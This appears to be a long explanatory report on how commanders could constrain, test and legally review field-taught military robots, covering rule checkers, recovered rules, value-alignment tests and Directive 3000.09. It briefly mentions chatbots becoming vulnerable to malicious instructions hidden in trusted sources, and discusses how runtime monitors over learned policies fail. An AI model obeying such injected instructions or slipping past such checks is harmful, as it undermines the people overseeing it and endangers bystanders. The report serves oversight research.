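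### What the tests cover

| Design | What exists | Tests | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Prototype software | Simulated drone, two scenarios described in detail | Use on a real armed robot |
| Ethical Control | Mission language, ontology, four example naval missions | Logical queries and simulation | Field experiments with the ethical constraints |
| AULA | Software now in general simulations | No results yet | All military use |

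In the governor's first scenario, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Its ordinary software was set to attack every enemy it identified, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. As published, the search tries the most effective weapon first and stops once it finds an acceptable release point, so it never tested whether one of the drone's missiles, with a far smaller blast, might have spared the taxi.

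The researchers invented the weapon data and assumed that the drone could identify targets accurately, which they acknowledged was a major assumption. So the scenarios show that the logic works when targets are labeled correctly. Hyman, a science and technology writer, reports that a three-year, $300,000 Army grant paid for this proof of concept. Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback", and there was no sign of whether the Defense Department would use this one.

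Ethical Control's four missions get progressively harder, from staying with a sailor who has fallen overboard to fighting off pirates and dealing with a decoy. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) calls the decoy mission the most ethically challenging. In it, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. Robots that react immediately will attack the ship, which is a war crime. With the constraints in place, the robots can't attack until a human confirms what the ship is, so they report the threat and look for whoever is faking the signals.

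This is a good argument for requiring confirmation, but the researchers wrote both versions of the mission, so the outcome isn't a measurement. The query results in Brutzman's slides mostly list a mission's goals and how they connect, and the queries for testing the missions themselves were unfinished at the time. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* says simulations of several key scenarios now demonstrate the principles. Brutzman's project summary, also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describes field experiments as the next step.

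In their proofs, Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and they leave the meaning of each constraint outside the model. A proof can therefore show that the robot will turn back if it recognises a hospital ship, but not that it will recognise one.

AULA's military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone and two run on a remote server, so the chip can block a forbidden manoeuvre even when the drone loses its connection to the server. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

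The closest evidence cited comes from chatbots that advise on public services. Researchers put a layer of fixed rules around four leading models, and all four improved across about 12,600 scored answers. In an earlier study of ten models, a simpler layer narrowed the spread in refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. A fixed layer can therefore make quite different models behave more alike, but these systems answered single questions and took no actions. The simpler layer also made models more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in sources it presented as trustworthy, until the researchers added another check. A robot's rule checker has the same weakness if it trusts a false map or label.

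### Three rules for a guard robot

Suppose the battalion puts a machine gun on a second robot and sends it to guard the observation post. Its invented rules are:

- Stay south of the canal.
- Do not fire without the captain's approval.
- Fire only at someone who has committed a hostile act.

In the temporal logic from the river crossing, where G means "always", these become:

- G ¬north
- G (¬fire ∨ approved)
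- G (¬fire ∨ hostile)

The last two formulas have the same form, and a computer can evaluate all three almost instantly. The three differ in how the robot finds out whether "north", "approved" and "hostile" are true.

**The boundary is a geometric check.** The software compares the robot's position with a line on a map. The robot can't stop instantly, so it needs a margin. If d is its measured distance from the canal, it may keep driving towards the canal only while

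d ≥ e + vt + v²/(2b)

Here e is the largest likely error in the measured distance, v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before a command to stop takes effect, and b is how quickly the brakes slow the robot. With an error of 5 metres, a speed of 2 metres per second, a delay of half a second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot must start braking 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 metres from the canal.

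This check can fail when jamming increases the robot's position error. If the error rises to 30 metres, the robot has to detect the change and widen its margin to 33 metres. Engineers can test this by driving the robot towards a line on a training ground and measuring where it stops.

To check for approval, the software looks for a message with the captain's digital signature that names this target and this action and hasn't expired or been cancelled. The version of the formula with G requires a valid approval at the moment of each shot. A soldier might naturally say "don't fire until the captain approves", which in logic is ¬fire U approved. That formula places no limit on firing after the first approval, so one approval would permit every later shot.

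Even the better version can't show whether the captain looked at the picture before approving. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this about AULA, which would record a careless approval and who gave it but wouldn't prevent it. The signature also stays valid if the scene changes afterward, the same weakness as in Scout's truck demonstration.

**The hostile-act rule depends on a judgement.** Something has to turn camera images and sounds into a yes or a no before the formula can use them. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of hostile acts and wrongly labels 2% of harmless behaviour as hostile. If 1,000 people approach the post over several months and 5 of them commit a hostile act, the expected results are:

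- hostile acts labelled hostile: 5 × 0.95 ≈ 5
- harmless people labelled hostile: 995 × 0.02 ≈ 20

About four in five of the "hostile" labels are wrong, even though the classifier sounds accurate and the logic contains no errors. A higher confidence threshold, like the one in the governor, would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real attacks.

Engineers could split the label into smaller ones, such as "fired a weapon", "fired at our troops" and "is still armed". This helps because they can test a gunshot detector on a range. But "fired at our troops" still depends on a judgement about what the person was trying to do, and a farmer shooting at a stray dog in front of the post may look much the same to a camera as a gunman shooting at the post.

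The governor would accept the label if the label's confidence was high enough. Ethical Control would send the question to a human commander, who must confirm the target's identity and order any lethal force. AULA could query a software evaluator, but it leaves the decision on whether a target is lawful to the commander and the legal officer. In effect, Ethical Control and AULA replace the hostile-act rule with an approval rule. That seems right, but neither turns the hostile-act rule itself into something a machine can check.

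### Putting the rules above a taught behaviour

The sergeant's unarmed supply robot is an easier case. It learned to drive close to the farmhouse walls, and the captain's new order is to keep vehicles at least 50 metres from the houses. Someone marks the houses on the map, and from then on:

1. The taught policy proposes a steering command.
2. The checker predicts where that command would take the robot over the next few seconds.
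3. If the predicted path stays outside the 50-metre zones, the command goes through.
4. If it doesn't, the checker stops the robot and records the block.

The robot now keeps away from the families without retraining, but its policy hasn't changed. A tenth of a second later the policy proposes the wall again, the checker blocks it, and the robot stays at the edge of the zone with the blood still on board.

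A better arrangement is to rule out whole routes that enter a zone, as with the captain's deadline for the batteries. This works for a robot like the Husky, which compares many paths. A cloned policy may propose only one action at a time, so engineers would have to give it a fallback, such as a conventional planner that takes over when an action is blocked.

The checker's blocks can also show when a robot's training no longer fits its orders. If the checker stops the robot at the same farmhouse every night, someone should tell the sergeant who taught it.

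No lesson should be able to change the checker the way one takeover shrank the Jackal's safety margin. AULA sensibly lets a learned component help oversee an AI system only by denying an action, escalating it or asking for further approval. The component can never turn "deny" into "allow". If the same rule applied to field teaching, the sergeant could teach her robot to give a well extra room but not to enter a forbidden schoolyard.

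AULA also treats an unauthorised learning update as grounds for withdrawing a system's authority. For a field-taught robot, this would make the unit decide who may approve a lesson, because otherwise one new drive could leave the robot without permission to move. It may also leave a gap, since the system finds such changes only when it next verifies the robot's software. (A change to an armed robot may need a fresh legal review as well.)

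Brutzman argues that machine learning can help classify sensor data but is not appropriate for following rules of engagement. This suggests a reasonable division of labour in which the robot learns how to drive and people write down where it may go. However, a rule about inhabited houses still depends on identifying which houses are inhabited, so the two tasks can't be completely separated.

### Permitted actions that still go wrong

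A robot can obey every rule and still defeat the commander's purpose. For example, the supply robot could stay 50 metres from the houses, keep south of the canal and arrive on time, but reveal the post's location to the enemy by driving along the top of a bare hill at noon.

The captain could add a rule against hilltops in daylight, but the robot might next reveal the post by leaving tyre tracks in fresh snow, and no list will cover everything. Making commander's intent a clause, as AULA proposes, wouldn't solve this, because the robot still can't observe whether the enemy has discovered the post.

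The pirate mission in Brutzman's slides raises a similar question about whether a robot that runs low on ammunition should fight on or stay in reserve. The rules might permit either choice, and the better one depends on what the commander most wants to protect.

Rules that apply to one action at a time can also miss what several actions do together. Suppose three roads are the only ways out of a village, and a rule requires that civilians always have a way out. Three robots each have permission to park across a different road. Once they have parked, each robot's checker confirms that it is in a permitted place, even though together the robots block every way out.

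The governor has a version of this problem because it assesses each attack separately and keeps no running total. Its table of acceptable harm allows "low" damage to civilians and their property when the target is fairly unimportant, so ten attacks in one afternoon could each pass as "low".

Engineers can fix such gaps once they identify them. A component that receives all three robots' positions could enforce "at least one road stays open", and a counter could limit total harm. AULA similarly includes ceilings for a whole group of systems. But somebody has to anticipate the combined effect, and a shared count is hard to maintain when the robots can't communicate.

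### Can the hardest rules be written at all?

Critics can argue that the most important rules on the use of force are hard to write as limits a machine can check. Proportionality requires weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, but the two have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the rest of the operation. A vital bridge, for example, may become worthless as a target once the enemy has crossed it.

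The governor handles this with a table. Someone rates the target's importance from 1 to 5, the software estimates the damage as none, low, medium or high, and the table shows whether that damage is permitted. At level 1 it permits no damage to civilians or their property, and at level 5 it permits high damage. The researchers said these values were purely hypothetical. The more basic problem is that the table is simple only because a person has already made the difficult judgments that this convoy is a 2 and that one civilian death counts as "low".

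Hostile intent has the same problem. A machine could check all three conditions in the earlier rule about vehicles near the observation post: leaving the road, speeding up towards the post and ignoring a flare. But a father driving an injured child to the soldiers for help might do all three. A soldier can treat the list as guidance and look for other clues, which a machine that applies it exactly would not do.

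Supporters can reply that machines don't need to make these judgements if commanders use the machines only where the checkable rules are enough. A ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at the speed of a missile doesn't need to assess anyone's intentions. On land, a commander and a lawyer might decide that a robot may attack tanks in one empty stretch of desert between two and four in the morning. The robot then has to check only its location, the time and the type of vehicle. "Tank" is still a label from a classifier, but engineers can test it far more thoroughly than "hostile".

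The designs already include limits a machine can check. The governor's drone could attack only inside designated zones, and AULA similarly sets limits on area, period and target type. Brutzman and colleagues propose four levels of qualification for robots, ranging from rescues near the ship to lethal force in places where the enemy is trying to deceive the robot.

I find this reply persuasive for supply robots, whose limits mostly concern places, times and approvals, but less so for armed ones. Someone must judge which setting is suitable, and that judgement can go out of date, as when the families moved back into the farmhouses. A tank crew may also try to surrender. Short time limits and a reliable way to cancel the mission would reduce these risks, but land where only tanks are likely to appear is rare in a war fought among villages.

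An armed robot would be safer if it used uncertain labels only to withhold fire. If the classifier finds no hostile act, the checker blocks the gun. If it finds one, the robot still needs the captain's permission to fire. In the example above, the 20 false alarms would then take up some of the captain's time instead of killing 20 people. However, the robot will sometimes fail to fire during a real attack, so the soldiers at the post can't rely on it as their only defence.

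## Checking what a robot has learned

A rule checker can stop a robot at the edge of a forbidden zone, but it doesn't show why the robot was heading there. To find out, an officer could read the learned behaviour as a list of steps, have software express it as a rule, or test the robot on choices where the officer already knows the right answers. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on tasks simpler than a supply run.

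### Reading a taught procedure

The US Army has already fielded a system that learned from its users' demonstrations, although it ran on office computers, not a robot. Army staff used a program called Command Post of the Future to share maps, tables and reports, and routine jobs in it took many clicks. *Learning By Demonstration to Support Military Planning and Decision Making* (Garvey, Gervasio and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool from the research institute SRI that recorded someone doing a job and turned the recording into a reusable procedure. *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) reports how the tool reached units in the field from the summer of 2010.

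A typical job was making a storyboard, a visual summary of an event such as a downed aircraft. A staff officer would lay out the template, centre a map on the crash site and fill in the details. The tool replaced the specifics with variables, so "centre the map on this aircraft" became "centre the map on the event". It could also turn repeated actions into a loop.

The steps were readable because the developers chose to record actions as people describe them. Recording every small change in the data would have been easier, but it produced long procedures that were hard to understand and didn't transfer well to new cases. A robot's log has the same problem, so somebody has to build software that translates small changes like "steer four degrees left" into readable steps like "follow the tree line."

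Most users were unwilling to demonstrate a job more than once, so the tool had to generalise from one example. Suppose an officer makes a storyboard about an ambush and sends it to the medical officer because soldiers were hurt. The tool might learn to send every storyboard to the medical officer. A colleague who reads the steps can spot this mistake and remove it, which is a big advantage over a neural network. But the steps don't include the officer's reason, so the colleague has to know or guess that the medical officer should get only storyboards about incidents with casualties.

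SRI's early version displayed learned procedures and helped users edit them, flagging mistakes and suggesting fixes. The developers later built a new editor for the Army's program so users could correct a procedure without demonstrating it again.

Users at an Army exercise in December 2008 said the tool saved time "and that time equals lives". In May 2010, a unit used it during three weeks of training at Fort Irwin, California. The Army concluded from questionnaires that the tool significantly improved the unit's work with the program and in some cases cut hours of work to minutes.

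Fischer's *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness* describes a controlled trial with less conclusive results. Twelve people, nearly all retired soldiers, played two brigade staffs at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Each team worked once with the tool and once without it.

| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time to submit a report | 9 min 13 s | 10 min 0 s |
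| Quality of staff products (1 to 5, higher is better) | 2.89 | 2.53 |
| Quiz score on the situation | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.85 | 2.06 |

All four averages favour the tool, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.057 for the self-ratings, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but according to the results chapter, that figure compares the first trial with the second, regardless of which trial used the tool. Because the teams used the tool in opposite orders, its effect appears in the interaction between team and trial, where the p-value was 0.125.

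Fischer also asked people whether the software had done things they didn't want or had to undo. The answers were similar with and without the tool, but people can only report the unwanted actions they notice. Neither this trial nor the Fort Irwin assessment measured how often a reader catches a fault in a learned procedure, which is what an officer would most need to know before relying on such a reading.

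The developers didn't think readable steps were enough. They worried that users would teach procedures with harmful side effects, such as damaging important data. Many users had also learned the program informally from colleagues. In the first release, only a small group of trained support staff could teach or change procedures, while ordinary users could only run them from a library. A unit with field-taught robots could similarly let any soldier record a drive but allow only a few trained people to release what the robot learns from it.

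Moving a procedure to another unit was also difficult. Each procedure referred to its own unit's data, such as a table of significant events, and somebody had to redirect it to the new unit's table. Although every step was visible, Myers and colleagues found that redirecting a complex procedure took "deep knowledge" of its author's intent and of the unit's data, so human experts did it.

### Recovering a rule from the drives

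A neural network that steers a robot has no written steps that a person can read, but software can sometimes work out a rule that would explain the demonstrations. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) does this with the kind of logic used for the river crossing. In its main example, a robot arm has to fill a cup, grasp it and then deliver it.

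Many earlier methods also needed examples of the task done wrong. Providing these could mean spilling a full cup or, worse, sending a soldier into a minefield. Chou and colleagues use only successful demonstrations and assume that the person is reasonably efficient. For example, the formula "eventually deliver the cup" fits every demonstration, but delivering an empty cup would have been quicker. Since the person filled it anyway, the rule must require a full cup. The software rejects formulas that don't explain this extra effort, and under mild assumptions it returns the shortest formula that fits.

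Preferring the shortest formula is sensible, but it can remove the condition that a commander cares about most. Suppose the captain's order is to stay off the road while the enemy holds the ridge. In logic, where "ridge" means that the enemy is on the ridge, this is

G (¬ridge ∨ ¬road)

The enemy was on the ridge during all four of the sergeant's drives, so a shorter formula fits them equally well:

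G ¬road

The recovered rule tells the robot never to use the road. An officer who compares it with the order can see that the order's condition is missing. The officer doesn't need to know logic, because software can search for a situation in which the two rules disagree and describe it in words: "The enemy has left the ridge. The order allows the road, but the learned rule forbids it." The captain can restore the condition before the enemy leaves the ridge.

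Other rules contain a number, such as a minimum distance. Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications*, recovered rules of this kind from people who guided a robot's arm by hand as it moved objects across a table. There were three types of user, who differed in how cautiously they moved. The method has three stages:

1. A neural network learns to predict whether a given type of user would accept a given path across a given table.
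2. The software adds an object to the scene, such as a wine glass, and checks whether the set of acceptable paths changes. If it does, that type of user cares about the object.
3. The software then looks for the numbers that complete the rule, such as how close the arm may come to the glass.

The method identified the right type of user in 99% of cases, with a range of 97.8% to 99.8%, but it was choosing among three known types, and the figure does not measure how accurately it could recover a distance. The software tried the altered scenes on the neural network rather than on the people, so a mistake in the network would carry over into the rule. The training data included both acceptable and unacceptable paths, but the sergeant's four good drives would supply only acceptable ones.

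In an invented example, the closest the sergeant came to a farmhouse wall on her four drives was 3.1, 2.8, 3.4 and 2.6 metres. A simple version of the method would report "stay at least 2.6 metres from walls". The captain's new order is to stay at least 50 metres from inhabited houses. Software could list the disagreements in both directions:

| Situation | Learned rule | Order | What the officer should do |
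|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres from an inhabited house | Allowed | Forbidden | Block the behaviour |
| 2 metres from an empty barn | Forbidden | Allowed | Decide whether the extra caution matters |

A disagreement in the first row is urgent, while one in the second may only cost time.

Agreement between the learned rule and the order is harder to interpret. If the order had required only 2 metres, the learned rule would satisfy it, but the sergeant may have stayed 2.6 metres away because the path ran there. On a narrower path, she might have driven closer.

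A rule recovered from the drives describes those drives, so a policy trained separately on them may not follow it. The unit would have to test the policy against the rule or enforce the rule with a runtime constraint. SRI's procedures didn't have this problem because the computer carried out the same steps that appeared on the screen.

### Testing a learned reward with a few questions

An officer can test a robot that has learned a reward function without recovering a rule from it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a "driver's test", a short set of questions that separates robots whose rewards lead to the right behaviour from those whose rewards don't.

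Many sets of weights lead to the same choices, so the test doesn't look for a single correct set. In the sergeant's route example, the weights were *a*, the penalty per hundred metres travelled, and *b*, the extra penalty per hundred metres in view of the enemy.

Suppose the captain answers three questions. Each is a choice between the fully exposed 400-metre road and a longer route.

| Longer route | Captain's choice | Acceptable weights |
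|---|---|---|
| 600 m, with 100 m exposed | Longer route | *b* > 0.67*a* |
| 900 m, fully hidden | Longer route | *b* > 1.25*a* |
| 1,600 m, fully hidden | Road | *b* < 3*a* |

Each answer rules out some combinations of *a* and *b*. The combinations left over are the acceptable ones:

1.25*a* < *b* < 3*a*

With *a* = 1, the sergeant's original choice of the 600-metre route fits both *b* = 1 and *b* = 2. The 900-metre question distinguishes them because the hidden detour costs 9 either way, while the road costs 8 if *b* is 1 and 12 if *b* is 2. The robot with *b* = 1 takes the road and fails. A robot with *b* = 4 passes that question but fails the next one, because it chooses a 1,600-metre detour costing 16 over a road costing 20.

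For any number of features, each question gives a condition of the form

w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) > 0

Here w is the robot's list of reward weights (costs with the sign reversed), and Φ is the list of a path's totals, such as its length and its exposure. Together the conditions enclose a flat-sided region, and a robot passes if its weights lie inside. Each condition must use "greater than" because "at least" would pass a robot with all its weights at zero. That robot would rate every route equally, which contradicts none of the captain's answers, but it might still drive down the road.

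The software keeps the test short by removing questions whose answers follow from the others. Any weights that satisfy the 900-metre and 1,600-metre conditions also satisfy the 600-metre one, so the software can drop the 600-metre question. On a small map of an island, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions. One checked that the robot would rather reach its goal than wander, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

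A robot that passes a test of three hand-picked questions is guaranteed to choose correctly only in those three cases. The full method starts from a complete reward function for the tester. It compares the best action with every worse one at each place on the map, then removes the redundant comparisons. A robot that passes this fuller test is guaranteed to behave in a way the tester would also consider best anywhere on that map.

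The proof assumes that the robot always chooses what its own reward ranks highest, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. It works if the tester can read the robot's weights or ask which of two paths it prefers, but not if the tester can only watch the robot, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same place.

A robot like the Husky comes closest to meeting these conditions, because an engineer can read its weights as a list of numbers. A cloned policy may not maximise any reward. An officer could still give it the three route choices, but its choices would be weak evidence of how it would choose on a fourth.

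Shared features are a bigger difficulty. The Husky had no feature for what an enemy could see, so it might choose the hidden route because it had more walls, and pass for the wrong reason. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be very complex, that newer methods help robots detect when a feature is missing, and that an approximate test is still useful. That is fair, but the officer would need to include some questions where the hidden route has no walls.

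Few captains could write down a complete reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a person's answers to software that asked them to compare pairs of paths in a driving simulation. When a computer program simulated the person's answers, the best tests judged every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, chosen from 100 comparisons. In a pilot with real people's answers, the test was right 72% of the time. That is promising for a pilot, but an officer would need much higher accuracy before relying on the test to release a robot.

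A robot that passes a test on one map may still behave badly on another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to test a robot for every environment with the same possible states and the same reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which is possible in some simulations but not on a training ground. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, a 2024 dissertation, points out that checking a policy in every possible state is often impossible for tasks such as driving.

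Even an imperfect test has an advantage over more demonstrations, because the commander can supply the answers instead of the teacher. When the captain orders the batteries delivered by dawn even if the enemy sees the robot, her answer to the 900-metre question changes to "road". The robot with *b* = 2 then fails the test, and she learns this before it sets off.

### When the robot asks

A robot can also ask soldiers questions. Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* (2021) describes a model that lets a robot ask about unfamiliar words, objects, places and actions. The researchers first studied how people ask questions when controlling a robot, and used the results to decide which kinds of question the robot could ask. The model tracks what the robot has learned from its cameras and from speech, and picks the question likely to teach it the most.

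Suppose a soldier asks for a tool whose name the robot has never heard, and there are four unfamiliar tools on the bench. Two are red and two are blue, but each has a different shape. The robot should ask about shape, because the answer would identify the tool, while asking about colour would leave two possibilities.

As of 2021, the researchers had shown this only in a virtual environment, where a robot learned to put tools away. Felix Gervits, who worked on the model, said open-ended questions such as "What does the object look like?" were a problem because the robot might not understand the reply. Today's language models handle such replies much better.

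Gervits also argued that the approach is explainable, because the robot's questions come from its own record of what it knows and doesn't know. A soldier can learn from a question that the record has a gap. The robot's silence is less informative, because the sergeant's robot recognises every wall along its old route and so has nothing to ask about.

An engineer could also have the robot ask about the choices from the driver's test whenever the order has changed since its last lesson. It might ask, "Should I take 900 metres under cover or 400 metres on the open road?" As with the river rule, that question should go to the captain, not whoever is nearest.

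### Certifying that a robot copies its teacher

Other research tries to guarantee mathematically that a robot will stay close to what its teacher would have done. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) addresses two reasons it might not. The learned policy makes small errors that can build up, as with the cloned drivers described earlier. The real world also differs from the engineers' model, for example because of wind or a heavier load.

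The approach combines two existing methods. The first changes the training to penalise most heavily the errors that would grow as the robot keeps moving. The second adds a fast controller underneath the learned policy. This controller needs no training and continually corrects for the difference between the model and reality.

The two guarantees add up. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the learned policy stays within 0.4 metres of the teacher's path in the model, and the lower controller keeps the real robot within 0.3 metres of where the model puts it. The real robot then stays within

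0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 metres

of the teacher's path. The actual guarantee covers the whole spread of places where the robot might be, since wind and starting position vary. It also relies on assumptions about the robot's dynamics and a known range of starting conditions, and the paper tests it only in numerical experiments.

A certificate like this would be very useful once an officer had approved the teacher's path. If the sergeant came no closer than 52 metres to an inhabited house and the limit is 50, the robot would stay at least 51.3 metres away. But if she passed 2.6 metres from a farmhouse wall, the certificate would guarantee that the robot also passes within 3.3 metres of it, even if families have since moved in.

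### A record for one taught behaviour

Each of these checks is of little use unless people can later find out which version of the robot passed it. *PAL Boot Camp* (Lange, Carlin and colleagues, 2007) examined how the US Navy could approve software assistants that keep learning after deployment. These assistants came from the research programme that also produced SRI's tool. The researchers proposed programming an assistant with basic knowledge, training it in a simulated operation and then deploying it, with measurements between the stages.

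They also warned of a "disaster" outcome, in which people keep using an assistant while the team's performance steadily worsens. A test on the day of the lesson would miss this, so someone has to test again later.

The record below expands on the earlier idea of storing each lesson with its order, approver and expiry date. It is a synthesis, not an existing military form, and its entries are invented.

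| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Night supply run to the observation post by the covered route |
| Taught by | The supply sergeant, by remote control |
| When | Four nights, 3–6 May |
| Order | Order 14: keep the post supplied without giving away its position |
| Conditions at the time | Enemy on the ridge, farmhouses empty |
| Teacher's reason | Stay out of sight of the ridge |
| Data | Four recordings, with a code that shows if anyone has altered the files |
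| Software | Version numbers of the planner, the learning software and the terrain classifier, and a copy of the earlier settings |
| What the robot learned | Cost of 1 per 100 m travelled, extra 2 per 100 m exposed; stay 2.6 m from walls |
| Tests passed | The captain's route questions; five supervised night runs |
| Not tested | Daylight, snow, people near the route |
| Approved by | The captain, 8 May, after comparing the learned rule with the order |
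| Next test | 12 May, using the same questions |
| Expires | 15 May, or earlier if the order changes, the enemy leaves the ridge or anyone moves into the farmhouses |

This lesson would have expired two weeks after the last drive, so the robot would not have followed the farmhouse walls past the families. A new captain would also have learned from the conditions entry why the route ran there.

The list of untested conditions may be the most useful entry and the easiest to leave out. The tests that the robot passed can look more convincing than they are. Five clean runs in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that it complies at least 55% of the time. (An armed robot would also need whatever testing the law requires.)

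The record can't show a reason the sergeant didn't give. If she kept to the trees out of habit and wrote "stay out of sight" afterwards because it sounded right, every entry would still look correct. The record also can't show a misleading cue that was present in every test, like the dashboard light that a driving model learned to use as a signal to brake. If the exposure map wrongly shows a stretch of path as hidden, the robot can answer all the captain's questions correctly and still drive in full view of the ridge.

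Each record covers one behaviour, so it can miss what happens when two lessons combine. The sergeant might teach the robot to stay close to walls, and another soldier might teach it to speed up on firm ground. Both lessons could pass their separate tests, but together they could make the robot drive fast along a paved lane, close to people's front doors. To catch this, someone would have to test the robot again with both lessons loaded.

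The expiry conditions also depend on people outside the supply section. If a patrol reports the families' return only to the intelligence staff, the lesson stays in force until 15 May.

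## Legal review of a weapon that changes after fielding

A state's lawyers normally check whether a new weapon is legal before any unit receives it, in a process called a weapons review. They assume that soldiers will use the weapon in the form they reviewed, but a field-taught robot can change from that form within an afternoon.

The problem arises for the guard robot with the machine gun, but barely for the sergeant's supply robot, which carries no weapon. The two texts that matter most here are Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2023 policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

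### Article 36 and the states it binds

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. "Means" roughly covers the equipment forces fight with, and "method" covers how they fight with it. The article prescribes no procedure, and states don't have to publish their reviews.

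More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Australia, China and Russia. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either. The US reviews new weapons anyway, under a policy that dates from 1974. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol have a legal duty to conduct such reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, argues that they do, because every state must avoid using unlawful weapons.

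Article 36 is hard to apply to a robot that learns because it doesn't specify how much an old weapon has to change before it counts as "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, which isn't binding, recommends another review when a force modifies a weapon that has already passed one. But the guide was written more for deliberate engineering changes than for what a robot learns when a soldier drives it for an afternoon.

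There is also a good argument for covering teaching in the original review. Reviewers are supposed to consider a weapon's normal or expected use, which includes teaching if the robot is sold with a teaching function. They should therefore ask what soldiers could teach the robot as well as what it does on delivery.

### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The guard robot is semi-autonomous as long as the captain has to approve each target.

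With either kind, people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, and doesn't require someone to steer it. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. This standard is looser than most versions of meaningful human control.

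The directive also makes commander's intent part of the test. A weapon must complete an attack within limits on time, area and other factors "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

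The phrase "commander and operator intentions" implies that both people want the same thing. With a taught robot they may not, because the operator's intention may be weeks old and the commander's may be from that morning. The directive has no rule for that conflict. Ordinary military authority would settle it in the commander's favour, but only if somebody noticed it.

A change to a weapon can trigger three kinds of check:

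| Check | What triggers it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | "Any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing | The service that owns the weapon, as the Pentagon's operational testing office directs |
| Legal review | An intended "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | The service's lawyers |
| Senior review | A change that takes an approved autonomous weapon outside the scope of its approval | Three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding |

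The Congressional Research Service reads the retesting rule as covering changes "due to machine learning". The directive's section on testing doesn't mention machine learning, but "any further changes" is broad enough to support that reading. The stated purpose of the retest is narrower, since testers must confirm that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features and look for new ways the system can behave. A robot whose emergency stop and fire controls still work could pass even if its new habit no longer suits the captain's purpose.

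Under the directive, officials must also verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Field teaching could help because a soldier who sees a fault could start correcting it the same day, although testing the correction would take longer.

It is hard to tell how reviewers treat learning systems in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would not discuss particular weapons when reporters asked about reviews under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since required an annual report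 on approvals and notice of any waiver, so its members may know more than the public does.

### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

The analysis below uses the directive's January 2023 wording, which may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it isn't clear whether the department has issued one since. The law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but doesn't require it to notify the public. Anyone applying this analysis to a real weapon would need to check the current wording.

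Worried about a rushed update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would apply to a developer such as Scout AI if it retrained a delivered model overnight and sent it to the Army unannounced. The rule wouldn't cover a sergeant who teaches a robot in the field, because the sergeant works for the government.

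In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would help an investigator trace a bad shot back to a lesson. But the draft isn't law, and the Pentagon's budget request would have cut the operational testing office, which directs the retests, by two thirds. A force that lets its soldiers teach weapons would need many more retests.

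### Three lessons, two texts

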